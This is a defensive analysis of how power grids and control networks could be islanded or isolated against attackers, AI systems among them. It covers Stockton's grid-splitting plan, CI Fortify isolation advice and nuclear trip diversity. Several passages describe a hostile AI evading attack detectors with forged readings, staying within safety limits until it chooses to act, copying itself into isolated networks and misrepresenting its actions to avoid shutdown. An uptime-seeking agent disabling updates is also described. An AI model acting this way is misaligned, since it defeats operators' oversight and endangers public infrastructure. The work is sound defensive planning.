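People can separate a grid by hand when trouble builds slowly. In 1977, the operator on Long Island opened a connection to New York City about 45 minutes after lightning first hit the lines supplying the city. An island with too little generation leaves far less time. Take one with $S = 1{,}000$ megavolt-amperes (MVA) of generating capacity, an inertia constant $H$ of 4 seconds and a sudden shortfall $\Delta P$ of 200 megawatts. At a normal frequency $f_0$ of 60 hertz, the formula used earlier for the Plum Island grid gives

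$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2HS} = -\frac{60 \times 200}{2 \times 4 \times 1000} = -1.5 \text{ hertz per second}.$$

In 2003, automatic load shedding in most of the north-east began at 59.3 hertz, and generators disconnected automatically at about 57.5. If the frequency kept falling at its initial rate, this island would start shedding load in just under half a second and lose its generators in 1.7 seconds, too soon for an operator to respond. Load shedding can save the island, since US regions had to be able to shed at least 25 to 30 percent of their demand. But an attacker who disabled it beforehand would only have to keep it from working for two seconds.

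As the earlier example of a restarting grid showed, the same shortfall in power lowers the frequency far more slowly in a large grid than in a small one. This is one reason Stockton wants big islands. But the rate depends on the shortfall as a share of capacity, so if a large island and a small one each lose a fifth of their supply, their frequencies fall equally fast. The amount of power crossing an island's border when the breakers open therefore matters as much as the island's size.

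### Using borders that already exist

Stockton would base the islands on balancing authorities, the organisations that keep supply and demand equal within an area. The United States has 64 of them. Each connects to its neighbours through a few lines, called tie lines, and its staff already know the equipment inside its borders. He would merge the smallest, such as the ten in peninsular Florida, and end up with roughly a dozen islands. The largest would include PJM, which serves 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia.

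The islands would use existing power stations, which is their main advantage over microgrids. Microgrids are small networks that can run a hospital or a military base on their own generators. They cost about $2 million to $4 million per megawatt, and most still depend on water and other services from outside, whereas a multistate island would contain the waterworks as well as the hospital.

An island the size of PJM might also be large enough to suffer a cascade of its own. Stockton suggests that PJM and other very large systems prepare to split further into smaller islands, though not everywhere. The District of Columbia, for example, uses about 83 times as much energy as it produces, so it has to stay connected to another area.

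In December 1982, wind brought down transmission towers in the western United States, and an automatic scheme should have split the region's grid into two planned islands. Parts of the scheme acted late, partly because of an unreliable communication channel, and the grid broke into four islands. More than five million people lost power. In July 1996, relays did separate the western grid into five planned islands. Two million people still lost power, but for several hours at most. Planned separation can evidently work, but neither case involved an attacker, and in 1982 an unreliable channel still helped disrupt it.

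### Letting the grid trigger the split

Relays on the tie lines could open automatically when the grid reaches a dangerous state. They would act within a fraction of a second, as the devices that cut Spain off from France did in 2025. But the dangerous state is hard to define. Steve Naumann, a former vice president of the energy company Exelon, warned Stockton that the frequency might not fall far enough to trip such relays before a cascade began. Relays could also respond to swings in voltage and power, but they would have to distinguish swings the grid will survive from those it won't. If they open too early, they cut off neighbours who need the power and may cause a collapse.

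The official investigators of the 2003 blackout considered whether a region could have saved itself by deliberately separating from the rest of the grid, and advised against it. They thought the separation could cause swings as damaging as those it was meant to prevent. They also found nothing in that day's events that could have triggered it in time. Sensors have improved a great deal since then, so the second finding may no longer hold, but the first depends more on physics than on sensors.

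An attacker could make the problem worse by falsifying measurements, either to hide a collapse until it was too late to separate or to imitate one so that the grid split needlessly. An attacker who could alter the relays' settings could do the same without false measurements. One who knew the threshold could also push the grid towards it, much as selling pushed China's stock market towards its circuit breaker. A person would not have time to check in any of these cases.

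*Operational Mitigation of Cyberattack-Induced Cascading Failures in Power Systems* (Hashemi, Panteli and colleagues, 2024) describes a trigger designed to detect the attack itself. In simulations of a standard test grid with 39 connection points, attackers sent false commands to open lines or, like Stuxnet, replayed old measurements to hide a disturbance. The detector compares voltages at neighbouring points. A real disturbance moves them all together, so a point is suspect if its readings stay steady while its neighbours' jump. If the detector finds an attack and a line is also overloaded, the program draws islands around the affected equipment. This reduced the demand left without power by up to 47 percent.

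The detector caught 9 of 10 attacks and raised 2 false alarms in 90 harmless cases, so 9 of its 11 alarms were genuine. But a tenth of the test cases were attacks, and real attacks are much rarer. If one disturbance in 1,000 were an attack, only about one alarm in 26 would be genuine. Requiring an overload as well as an alarm before splitting the grid would prevent some needless splits. The method also took up to 5 seconds from detection to separation, while the island in the calculation above could lose its generators in 1.7 seconds.

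Hashemi and colleagues chose the targets at random, and the attackers did not try to evade the detector. An AI system could evade it by generating false readings that matched changes in the neighbours' real ones. It would need to see those readings in real time, which is difficult for an intruder at one substation but easy for an insider in the control room.

Stockton suggests research into AI analytics that could help decide, in the very short time available, when a cascade is imminent. Such a system might well be better than a fixed setting at assessing a swing. It would also control whether the grid splits, and nobody could review its decision first. If the system were working against its operators, it could make the wrong decision directly, without having to deceive a separate trigger.

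### Separating on the president's order

The alternative is to split the grid before the damage begins. US law lets the president declare a grid security emergency when an attack is under way or imminent, and the secretary of energy can then order utilities to take any measures needed to protect the grid. Stockton proposes that the secretary issue a series of orders as the threat grows. Utilities would first start extra generators, some of which need more than 12 hours, and bring lines back from maintenance. They would then confirm which tie lines to open and prepare to work without their control systems. Finally, regions that import power would gradually disconnect customers and reduce their imports before utilities opened the tie lines.

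These preparations make the separation much gentler. If almost no power is crossing the border when the breakers open, $\Delta P$ is close to zero and the frequency barely moves. Crews would also have time to go to the tie lines, open the breakers and set them to local control, so that an intruder could not close them again while the islands were out of step. This would bring the split close to human-only actuation, which is impossible with an automatic trigger.

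Falsified grid data would matter much less, but the attacker could interfere with the decision instead, for example by striking without warning. Stockton thinks an attack with no preceding crisis is unlikely, but he ranks a surprise attack that the warning systems miss as the most dangerous possibility. He also worries that a president might delay such a disruptive order until the damage had begun. Anyone inside the utilities' networks could also see the preparations, so an adaptive attacker could wait for the preparations to start and attack before they were complete.

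An attacker could also provoke a separation without ever intending a real attack. Suppose that separating costs $C$, that a nationwide collapse would cost $L$, and that islands would avoid a fraction $q$ of that loss. If $p$ is the chance that an attack would cause a collapse, separating makes sense when

$$p > \frac{C}{qL}.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that splitting the grid leaves 5 percent of national demand unserved for three days, equivalent to losing all power for 0.15 days. Suppose also that a collapse would be equivalent to losing all power for 10 days, and that islands would prevent half of that loss. Splitting the grid is then worthwhile if the probability of collapse exceeds $0.15/5$, or 3 percent. An attacker who could make the danger look that large would get the United States to cut off some of its own customers, and could do it again the following month. Better islands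 make this easier because they lower the threshold. If they prevented 90 percent of the loss, it would fall to 1.7 percent.

Stockton expects fear of American retaliation to discourage such bluffs. That is plausible for China, but an AI system acting on its own might have nothing that the United States could threaten. The plan also depends on a warning trigger, which looks considerably weaker against an AI than against the opponent he designed it for. A state would probably attack during a worsening crisis, over Taiwan for example, and intelligence agencies know what to watch for. An AI system preparing to act against its operators might give no such warning signs, because it would not have to move troops or quarrel with anyone first.

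Finally, the attacker could forge the order with a faked voice or video, or block the real one. A sequence of orders gives some protection against forgery, because a sudden instruction to separate would look odd to operators who had received none of the earlier ones. Utilities could also confirm each order through a separate channel, using codes agreed in person. But the government and the industry have not even discussed sample orders for protecting the grid before an attack, only ones for restoring power.

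A former grid regulator whom Stockton consulted objected to giving the president sole control. "We could have an X post and the entire grid would segment," the regulator warned. Utilities and regional operators understand the condition of the grid far better than the White House, and presidential orders would take authority away from them. Stockton replies that the real process would presumably be more structured and draw on the intelligence agencies, but he accepts the point about expertise and wants the Department of Energy to write the orders with the industry. Joint drafting would help prevent badly designed orders but would do less to prevent an impulsive one, since the law requires consultation only as far as is practicable in the emergency.

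### Using both triggers

Stockton favours a hybrid. Operators would separate the grid on warning, with automatic separation as a fallback if the warning never came or the order did not get through. He acknowledges that operators who separate early give up the chance to save the whole interconnection with ordinary emergency measures, and that some of those separations will prove unnecessary.

The hybrid covers a surprise attack better than the warning trigger alone, but it also gives an attacker two ways to cause a needless split. A plant with two safety systems that can each stop the process has the same weakness. Operators could reduce this risk by arming the automatic relays only during a declared emergency, but then the fallback would not work in a surprise attack, when it is most needed. Which risk is worse depends largely on how well the relays can detect a cascade, and nobody has shown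 that they can do so reliably.

Regions that generate less electricity than they use would suffer the most. California imports more electricity than any state except Virginia, some of it from power stations in Arizona and Utah and from dams in the Pacific Northwest. All of these would be outside its island. Its operators would have to keep hospitals, waterworks and military bases supplied and leave many other customers without power. Extending the island to include the distant power stations would leave other islands short of power, and the longer transmission lines might make a cascade inside it more likely.

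How bad this is depends on how far supply falls short of demand. Suppose an island can meet 80 percent of its demand and critical customers use 30 percent. That leaves 50 percent for the other customers, who want 70, so with rotating outages each would have power for about 17 hours a day. That is unpleasant but much better than a blackout. If supply then fell to 50 percent of demand, they would have power for about 7 hours a day. New England could face such a drop. It gets half its power from gas, which arrives through a limited network of pipelines, and Stockton expects anyone who attacks the grid to attack the gas supply as well.

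Utilities also fear that customers who lose power when an island separates, or their relatives, will sue. Industry staff told him this was a "showstopping" problem, and he wants Congress to protect utilities from such lawsuits. Utilities also cannot fully rehearse a separation without cutting off some people's power. He suggests a partial test in which operators reduce power exchanges between regions to zero and then open selected breakers. This would test the switching and some of the preparations under calm conditions, but not the decision to separate.

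### Malware and shared equipment

Opening the tie lines stops power swings and abnormal voltages from spreading, but it does not disconnect the computer networks. Stockton states that islanding cannot prevent malware from moving between utilities, and he leaves that task to grid-wide cybersecurity measures. Disconnecting control systems from other networks is a separate step. If operators skip it, the intruder could still be in the island's systems after the island is electrically isolated.

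Malware may not need to spread between islands, because utilities in different islands buy the same equipment. An attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit it everywhere at once. Stockton warns that such attacks could amount to "the functional equivalent of cascading blackouts". He cites an industry survey in which more than 85 percent of utilities relied on inverters, the devices that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid, from companies with ties to the Chinese government and military. All of these inverters allow remote access.

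A shared flaw can make losing every island far more likely without changing the average loss, so its effect is easy to underestimate. Suppose there are 12 islands and an attack has a 10 percent chance of bringing down each one. If the failures are independent, the country loses 1.2 islands on average, and the chance of losing all 12 is one in a trillion. If one flaw determines whether they all fail or all survive, the average is still 1.2, but the chance of losing all 12 is 10 percent. If all 12 fail, no working neighbour can help with the restart, and that help is one of the main reasons for having islands.

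An AI system could be the shared component. Stockton notes that AI tools increasingly help grid staff assess incidents and choose responses. If most of the islands relied on copies of the same model, one hidden fault or hostile goal could affect all of those islands at once, however well the operators had drawn the borders. Using different models from different companies would reduce this risk. Staff could also keep, and practise, a simpler method of balancing each island's supply and demand without AI.

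### Islanding as a game

*A Game-Theoretic Framework for Controlled Islanding in the Presence of Adversaries* (Niu, Sahabandu et al., 2021) works out where an operator should draw the borders between islands if an attacker knows the plans. It treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other sees it before choosing. The operator first assigns a probability to each of several islanding plans. The attacker learns these probabilities, picks a limited number of substations to take over, and disconnects lines attached to them. The operator then draws one plan at random and carries it out.

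The operator wants to minimise the power flow disruption, meaning the total power that had been flowing on all the lines that either side disconnects. If the attacker cuts the set of lines $A$, the operator's plan cuts the set $I$, and line $l$ had been carrying power $P_l$, the operator chooses the probabilities $\mu$ to solve

$$\min_{\mu}\;\max_{A}\;\mathbb{E}_{I\sim\mu}\left[\sum_{l \in A \cup I} |P_l|\right].$$

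Each island in a plan must also be in one piece, generate enough power for its own demand and keep its lines within their limits. Generators that naturally swing together must stay in the same island.

A line cut by both the operator and the attacker counts only once toward the disruption, so the operator gains by cutting lines the attacker would have cut. Suppose a grid can split along either of two lines, each carrying 100 megawatts, and the attacker can cut one. If the operator always splits along the first line, the attacker cuts the second and the disruption is 200 megawatts. If the operator tosses a coin to choose the line, the attacker picks the same one half the time, and the average disruption falls to 150 megawatts.

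Niu and colleagues tested the method on six standard model grids with between 9 and 118 connection points, comparing it with choosing islands without considering the attacker. Their method did better in about 44 percent of cases and equally well in the rest, and on average it reduced the disruption by 12.27 megawatts. That is a small gain for grids that can carry thousands of megawatts. Most of the benefit of islanding evidently comes from having workable islands at all, and anticipating the attacker adds a little. The largest model took about a minute to solve, but the US grid has more than 55,000 substations. In the worst case, the number of rounds of calculation doubles with every added line, although the tests needed at most 21 rounds.

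The attacker in this game already knows the grid's layout, the power flows and the operator's strategy, which is much of what an AI might bring. Planning the attack is also fairly easy in this model. A simple procedure that keeps adding the most damaging remaining substation achieves at least 63 percent of the greatest possible damage, so a far more skilled planner could not do enormously better.

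Other assumptions would be harder to justify if the attacker were an AI. One is that the attacker can take over only a fixed number of substations, which makes sense if each one takes a human team weeks of work. An AI system that had learned to break into one might repeat the attack with little extra effort wherever a utility had installed the same equipment. The operator is also assumed to see the whole grid perfectly, which would not hold if the attacker falsified measurements. Finally, nobody is assumed to interfere with the commands that create the islands, but an attacker could do so by tampering with the relays.

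The attacker in the game also acts only once. A real attacker could wait for the islands to form and then attack the weakest. The model calculates steady power flows and leaves out the seconds of transition between them, so it cannot show whether an island would survive the separation.

Randomising the plan helps only if the attacker does not know which plan the operator has drawn. In the example with two lines, an attacker who learned the result of the coin toss would cut the other line every time, and the disruption would return to 200 megawatts. Operators must load the plan for an automatic split into the relays beforehand, where an intruder or an AI insider might read it. If they split the grid by hand after a warning, they can toss the coin just before the crews set out.

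## CI Fortify: cutting control systems off from other networks

CI Fortify, an Australian critical infrastructure (CI) programme that several allied governments now support, asks operators to prepare to disconnect the computers that control power lines and water pipes from the internet, the office network, suppliers and other utilities. The lines and pipes themselves would stay connected, whereas Stockton's islands would separate utilities electrically but leave their computer networks connected.

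The programme began in October 2025 with a short guide from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency. *CI Fortify* (ASD, 2025) recommends that operators be able to keep critical services running for three months with their vital systems isolated, and to rebuild those systems completely if necessary. CISA launched a US version in May 2026, which asks for isolated operation "for weeks to months", according to Cybersecurity Dive. On 28 July, CISA (2026) announced joint technical advice with ASD, the FBI and other partners on how to do this.

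The agencies were thinking mainly of criminals and of foreign states that hide in networks before a conflict. They do not discuss an AI system acting on its own, although the Australian Signals Directorate's *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems* cites advanced AI as one reason attackers are becoming more capable.

In 2021, a ransomware attack breached the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which runs the largest fuel pipeline in the United States. The company shut down all 8,850 kilometres of pipe as a precaution, and the East Coast had fuel shortages for a week. The company would have had less reason to shut down if it could have run the pipeline isolated from its office network.

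### Deciding what has to keep running

An operator starts by finding the smallest set of systems that can deliver the critical service. It also lists its critical customers, such as hospitals or military bases, and works out how many megawatts or litres a day they need. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, told reporters that electricity and transport companies can choose which customers to serve when they run short, but that water systems aren't designed to allow this.

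Deciding which systems are vital is difficult. Heidi Hutchison, a senior ASD official, told iTnews (*ASD to critical infrastructure ops*) that companies may regard a system as vital even though water would still flow without it. They may also overlook something in the office network that the control system needs.

Staff then map every connection to the vital systems. The joint advice, the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), lists suppliers' remote access, cloud services, radio and satellite links, and connections to other utilities. For each connection, staff should record who owns it, what data it carries and how long the service can run without it.

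One missed connection can be enough for an intruder. Suppose that a utility has 40 connections and that its staff have a 98 percent chance of finding each one (both numbers are invented). The chance that they find all 40 is

$$0.98^{40} \approx 0.45.$$

### Hidden dependencies

Some connections are hard to notice because they work in the background. Control-room computers often check passwords against the same directory as office computers. The two may also share storage, backups, the service that translates machine names into addresses, and the certificates that machines use to prove their identity. Many control-room computers also get the time from a server in the office network or on the internet.

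If staff disconnect the office network without replacing these services, the control room may seem fine until the shift changes and the incoming staff can't log in. Clocks also drift apart, so the records of a fault no longer show which breaker opened first. The agencies tell operators to build local versions of these services inside the OT network.

They also recommend testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because testing one system alone may not reveal that it depends on another. The length of the test matters too. If a system needs an outside connection to renew a certificate every 60 days, a weekend test would probably miss the problem, but a three-month isolation would reveal it.

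Operators also depend on people and supplies, and in a crisis many would want the same contractors, incident responders, fuel and water-treatment chemicals. The agencies advise operators to check what priority their contracts give them and to arrange emergency communications beforehand.

### Cables, encryption and settings

The agencies distinguish physical separation, which is permanent, from isolation, which is the ability to disconnect and keep working. An operator first gives its vital systems their own equipment, then disconnects the few remaining links in a crisis. The agencies call physical isolation the most effective form of protection.

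Many companies instead separate their networks with software settings. A virtual local area network, or VLAN, makes one switch behave like several, so office and control-room machines can share it without exchanging data. Access lists tell routers which traffic to block. The agencies rate these measures as only "minimally effective" and accept them as a temporary step. An intruder who gains control of network management can undo the separation by changing the settings. Some newer products configure a whole network from one central program, so a single stolen login might open every boundary at once.

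An AI system with that login could reopen a boundary seconds after staff had closed it, and could do so at hundreds of sites. It couldn't plug a cable back in, so the safest isolation points are those that people must operate by hand.

Encryption is the main alternative for utilities whose sites are far apart and depend on telephone companies' lines. The agencies advise treating all these lines as potentially hostile and encrypting their traffic with a dedicated device rather than features built into the industrial equipment. An intruder in the telephone network then can't read or forge commands but can still cut the line. Accidents can too. An outage at Telstra, an Australian telephone company, interrupted calls for millions of people and regional trains in Victoria on 8 July 2026, according to iTnews.

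| Method | What keeps the networks apart | How an intruder could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical isolation | Separate equipment and disconnected cables | Get someone to reconnect a cable or carry in an infected device |
| Encryption over shared lines | Secret keys and a dedicated device at each end | Steal the keys, take over a device or cut the line |
| Software settings | The configuration of shared equipment | Take over network management |

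The agencies also say that nobody on a less critical network should be able to control the batteries and generators that supply backup power to the vital systems. The 2015 attackers in Ukraine used that kind of control to schedule one company's backup supply to shut down during the outage.

After staff disconnect the cables, someone may reconnect the networks by mistake, for instance when a technician plugs the same laptop into both. The agencies therefore want staff to keep inspecting the routes that network equipment has learned and to test regularly whether a machine on one side can reach the other.

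### One-way links

A data diode lets data travel in only one direction. A common design puts a light transmitter at one end of an optical fibre and only a receiver at the other, so no software command can reverse the flow. An isolated power station could use one to send measurements to engineers outside, who could watch the station but not control it.

Diodes can also cause faults, because much software waits for a reply before it sends more data, and a diode blocks the reply. The agencies therefore tell operators to get expert advice before relying on one.

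An outward diode stops an AI adversary from sending commands through it to the isolated site, but the AI may still be able to monitor the site. If it has compromised the computers that receive the measurements, it can follow what the site is doing and could choose the best moment to telephone the staff with a false instruction. Operators can reduce this risk by sending out only the measurements that someone outside needs.

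### Cutting links in five steps

Complete isolation is expensive, so the agencies recommend approaching it gradually. Hutchison described it as "probably the last measure of resilience". The joint advice illustrates the process with a fictional electricity transmission company:

1. Staff working remotely lose access to the OT network.
2. Staff on the company's premises lose their remote access to it.
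3. The company cuts all links between OT and its other networks.
4. It cuts the less important links to other utilities' OT.
5. It isolates its vital systems completely.

By the last step, the company can no longer exchange data automatically with its neighbours or the regional system operator, so they would have to coordinate another way, perhaps by radio. Their grids would still be electrically connected, so a mistake by one could affect the others. The agencies advise companies to work through such problems with their neighbours beforehand.

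They also want operators to define in advance what triggers each step, and to keep a printed copy of the plan somewhere secure. Staff can read a paper plan when the servers are down, and an intruder can't alter it remotely.

A gradual plan suits a crisis that worsens slowly while the attacker is still outside the OT network. It works less well if the attacker is already inside, because the first cuts would reveal that more are coming. The plan can also be too slow. Ampyx Cyber cites a Microsoft report on hackers who used an AI tool and, in several cases, gained privileged access to cloud systems within three hours of first contact. Those were not control systems, but a company that holds a meeting before each of the five steps could easily take longer. Staff who find an intruder in the OT network should have the authority to go straight to the last step.

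An attacker might also fake a threat to make an operator isolate its control systems. This would do harm, but less than provoking a safety shutdown, because a prepared operator would keep supplying its critical customers.

### An AI outside and its code inside

Isolation works best against an AI system running outside the isolated network. Even if it has taken over a control-room computer, it needs a connection to see what is happening and send new commands. Once that connection is cut, it has to rely on whatever it left behind.

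Ordinary planted code follows instructions written in advance, as the malware in Kyiv did in 2016. Once the control system is isolated, the code can't get new instructions from the AI if a crew does something unexpected. Isolation therefore removes much of the adversary's ability to adapt. The remaining threat is closer to an accidental fault, although the AI may have chosen the fault to do as much damage as possible.

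Isolation itself could trigger that damage if the code is written to act when it loses contact with its controller. Investigators at Petro Rabigh feared this in 2017. ASD's original guide acknowledges that malicious actions may happen before isolation or start after it, which is one reason it also asks operators to be able to rebuild. CISA likewise tells US operators to assume attackers will already have some access to their OT networks.

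Rebuilding requires tested offline backups and spare equipment stored near where it will be needed. Staff should have both ready before they disconnect anything. They should also be ready to run equipment by hand from the moment of disconnection, in case planted code takes effect immediately.

To avoid being cut off, an AI system could first try to copy itself into the OT network. The most capable models need far more computing power than a typical control room has, but a smaller open-weight model might run on one good server. It would plan less well than the original but could still respond to what the staff did. None of the attackers in Ukraine, Poland or Saudi Arabia is known to have tried anything similar.

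### AI tools that the operator installed

A hostile AI system could already be inside the control network if the operator had installed it there. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by CISA and eight partner agencies, describes where companies typically use AI. Language models mostly run in business networks. Closer to the equipment, companies use smaller models to make predictions, such as when a machine will need maintenance. Cutting the links between OT and business networks would therefore separate most language models from the equipment. But manufacturers are increasingly building AI into OT devices, and some of these devices need an internet connection to work.

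CISA and its partners advise operators to ask whether such products can run on site without the manufacturer's cloud service. This makes sense for an operator that wants to keep using the product during isolation, but an AI tool that runs on site stays in the isolated network, where the manufacturer can no longer monitor it. A tool that depends on the cloud stops working when staff cut the link. The operator should decide for each tool whether it belongs in the minimum set. A program that predicts when bearings will wear out can probably stay off for three months, but one that balances supply and demand might be much harder to do without.

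The December 2025 guidance is voluntary, but it is fairly specific about how to manage without AI. Operators should:

- list every AI component and everything that relies on it;
- make sure that any process using AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control;
- set limits on performance and safety beyond which the process does revert;
- include ways to bypass or replace the AI in their safety and incident plans;
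- negotiate contracts that let them switch AI features off themselves.

CISA and its partners also advise against letting AI actively control equipment without human involvement and say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They warn that manual skills may fade and recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other sources, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

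These measures should work well if an AI tool becomes inaccurate, but less well if it is working against its operators, because it could keep its output within the limits until it chose to act. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), another joint publication, warns that AI agents may misrepresent their actions to avoid being shut down. An off switch that works through the tool's own software would therefore be a poor safeguard. Staff need to be able to unplug the computer it runs on, and to know that the plant will keep working when they do.

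An agent could also obstruct isolation without any hostile aim. The same publication gives the example of an agent told to maximise uptime that disables security updates because they require restarts. An agent with that goal might also try to keep open a connection that staff were trying to close, since closing it would interrupt some services. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out most work in a control room.

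Removing an AI tool doesn't undo what it has already done. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an AI assistant that had removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list to get its user a place, and could not reverse the change. In a power station, the equivalent might be an altered relay setting. After removing the tool, staff would have to compare the settings it had access to with copies made before it was installed.

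Rebuilding is also less reliable against a hostile model than against malware. Restoring a controller's program from a clean backup removes code that an intruder added later. But if the model itself has a hidden goal, any backup of it has the same goal, so the operator would have to rebuild without the model.

### Three months without updates

The agencies acknowledge that isolation creates its own risks. Isolated systems miss software updates, outsiders can no longer see what is happening in them, and staff have to carry data in and out on removable media such as USB sticks, which may be infected.

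Missed updates do little harm while the systems are isolated, since an outside attacker can't reach the flaws. The danger comes when staff reconnect the systems, because attackers may have had three months to learn how to exploit flaws that everyone else has fixed. AI tools could make that learning much faster. Operators should install the missing updates before reconnecting, but they have to bring those updates in from outside.

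Each transfer carries a small risk, and the risk adds up. Suppose that staff bring in two USB sticks a day for 90 days, and that one stick in 1,000 carries malware that the scanner misses. The chance that at least one infected stick gets in is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{180} \approx 0.16.$$

If staff bring in only one stick a week, or 13 in all, the chance falls to about 1.3 percent. The agencies warn that the machine that checks the sticks may stop receiving updates, in which case it would miss more as time passes. An AI adversary could greatly increase the chance by tampering with files it expects staff to need, such as an urgent update from a manufacturer.

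Losing outside monitoring probably matters most when the threat is an AI insider. Security companies and manufacturers would normally have some chance of noticing that a tool was behaving strangely. In an isolated network, only the operator's staff can notice, and they will be busy doing by hand what the network connections used to automate. An outward data diode would let outside specialists keep watching, but it would also bring the exposure described earlier.

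Against an outside attacker, isolation seems clearly worth these risks, because it removes the attacker's control and the infected USB stick is a much less reliable way back in. The benefit is smaller against an AI insider. Isolation stops the insider from getting help or coordinating with copies elsewhere, but it also leaves fewer people watching the insider. An operator that suspects one of its own AI tools should switch that tool off before cutting the outside links, or at the same time.

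### Who can isolate, and who has tried

ASD chose three months partly to force operators to plan properly. Hutchison said a company could manage without its billing system for a week or two, but three months would hurt. A company that has planned for three months is also better prepared if a crisis lasts six months.

She acknowledged that operators would have to spend money, possibly on redesigning their networks, and said the advice was meant to inform multi-year investment plans. The agencies have not estimated the cost, which will depend on how much equipment a company's office and control systems share and how many extra staff it needs to replace automated work.

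Some operators can't isolate every site, because their services may depend on the internet or their equipment may be spread over hundreds of unstaffed locations. *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance*, from the water industry's information-sharing centre, WaterISAC, says that complete physical isolation at every site is not feasible for many utilities. The agencies advise such operators to strengthen the boundary around their OT networks and prepare to rebuild quickly. That is sensible, but it leaves a connection that a capable AI system could keep attacking. A water utility might do better to isolate its treatment plant fully and accept weaker protection at remote pumping stations, provided that an intruder can't reach the plant from a pumping station.

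Most operators appear far from ready to isolate their control systems. The security company Forescout found that only 13 percent of OT network segments are fully isolated, and that OT devices often share parts of a network with other business equipment (Kovacs, 2026). The 13 percent figure describes everyday separation rather than the ability to disconnect in a crisis, so operators might be able to isolate some of the other segments after more work. But physical isolation requires physically separate networks, which many operators have evidently not built. Ampyx Cyber also reports that Censys, which scans the internet, counted 134,000 industrial control devices and systems that anyone online can reach.

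No public figures appear to show how many operators have tested running in isolation, let alone for three months. The closest evidence is a 2025 survey by SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation. Dragos' *SANS State of OT Security 2025* reports that 57 percent of respondents had a response plan specifically for OT incidents and that 25 percent tested their plans at least quarterly. The survey report itself, *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), found that only 14 percent felt fully prepared for emerging threats. A response plan may not include isolation, so the share that has tested isolation could be much lower than 25 percent.

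Nobody is required to close this gap yet. ASD has no enforcement powers, and Australia's Department of Home Affairs would have to decide whether to make any of the advice mandatory. The US programme isn't binding either, although the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) warns that companies will find the programme hard to ignore in a lawsuit or insurance dispute after an incident. CISA offers to assess how well individual operators could run in isolation, but in May it had started only the first couple of assessments. Layoffs and retirements had badly depleted the regional offices that were supposed to help.

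## Nuclear reactor shutdown: diverse and hardwired equipment

Isolation keeps an attacker's commands away from equipment. Nuclear engineers have gone further for reactor shutdown and built a mechanism that needs neither a network nor a power supply. They also use diversity more systematically than most industries, so reactors are a good test of how well diversity protects against an attacker who studies it.

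### Cutting power to the control rods

A pressurised water reactor, the most common kind, makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in a chain reaction that neutrons carry from one atom to the next. Control rods stop the reaction by absorbing neutrons. While the reactor runs, electromagnetic drives hold the rods above the core. To shut the reactor down, the protection system cuts the electricity to the drives, and the rods fall into the core under their own weight within a few seconds. Engineers call this a trip or a scram.

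The electricity passes through two trip breakers in a row, and only one has to open, as the NRC notes in a risk analysis of the Salem plant in New Jersey. At Salem, the protection system kept each breaker closed by supplying voltage to a small coil. When the voltage stopped, an "undervoltage attachment" mechanically opened the breaker, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Related to Plant Restart*. A cut cable or a dead protection system would therefore also shut down the reactor.

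An emergency pump needs electricity, a start command, a working controller and open valves, so an attacker can disable it by removing any one of the four. Control rods, by contrast, fall when they lose power. To prevent a trip, an attacker has to keep both breakers closed while the operators are trying to open them.

This advantage is limited because someone who controls the protection system's software could make it ignore a dangerous reading and keep the voltage on. The rods would then stay up until a person or a separate system cut the power. The design also makes needless shutdowns easy to cause, since interrupting the signal to one breaker is enough.

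### Salem, February 1983

On 25 February 1983, Salem Unit 1 was starting up when the water in its steam generators fell too low. The protection system sent a trip signal, but neither breaker opened. Operators tripped the reactor by hand about 30 seconds later, according to *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01*. NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failure to excessive wear from improper maintenance of the undervoltage devices. Both breakers had the same devices and poor maintenance, so the second breaker added almost no protection.

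The operators' switch worked because it used a shunt coil, which opens the breaker when powered. The automatic system did not use that coil. If the main mechanisms of both breakers had jammed, the switch would have failed too, and the operators would have needed other ways to stop the reactor, which the NRC described as slower.

There had been warnings. An NRC analysis treats one of the two breakers at the neighbouring Unit 2 as having failed during a trip on 6 January. The other breaker worked, which probably made the failure look less serious than it was. On 22 February, both of Unit 1's breakers failed, and operators tripped the reactor by hand without realising that the automatic trip had not worked. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* says that control room indications and computer data showed the failure, but staff missed it and restarted the reactor. The NRC fined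 the owners $850,000, its largest fine up to then.

Nobody was hurt. *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem*, by NRC staff, says the reactor was at low power both times. At full power, a 30-second delay could have been much more dangerous. The NRC warns that a failure to trip could rupture the reactor's cooling system and melt the core.

The NRC then required plants to analyse every unplanned shutdown before restarting. A similar analysis might also have exposed the attackers at Petro Rabigh in June 2017. The NRC also required many plants, including those of Salem's type, to connect the shunt coil to the automatic system. A trip signal at those plants now cuts power to one coil and supplies power to the shunt coil. Plants have to test the two coils separately, because a test of both together would pass even if one had failed.

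### A second way to respond

Regulators had worried about such failures since the mid-1960s. Lochbaum (2018), in *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*, writes that the industry resisted and that the two sides spent the 1970s exchanging studies. In June 1984 the NRC issued a rule that is still in force, *§ 50.62 Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram*. It covers cases where something fairly ordinary goes wrong at a plant and the automatic trip then fails.

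Every pressurised water reactor must have equipment, diverse from the trip system, that stops the turbine and starts an emergency supply of water to the steam generators. This equipment helps carry heat away and limit the pressure while the operators find another way to stop the chain reaction, but it does not insert the rods. Reactors made by Combustion Engineering or Babcock & Wilcox must also have a second, diverse system for cutting power to the rods. Salem's reactors came from Westinghouse, so the rule did not require a second trip system there.

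Boiling water reactors, the other common type, need a diverse way to insert the rods and a system that pumps in a solution of boron, which absorbs neutrons. The boron system provides stronger diversity because it doesn't depend on the rods moving.

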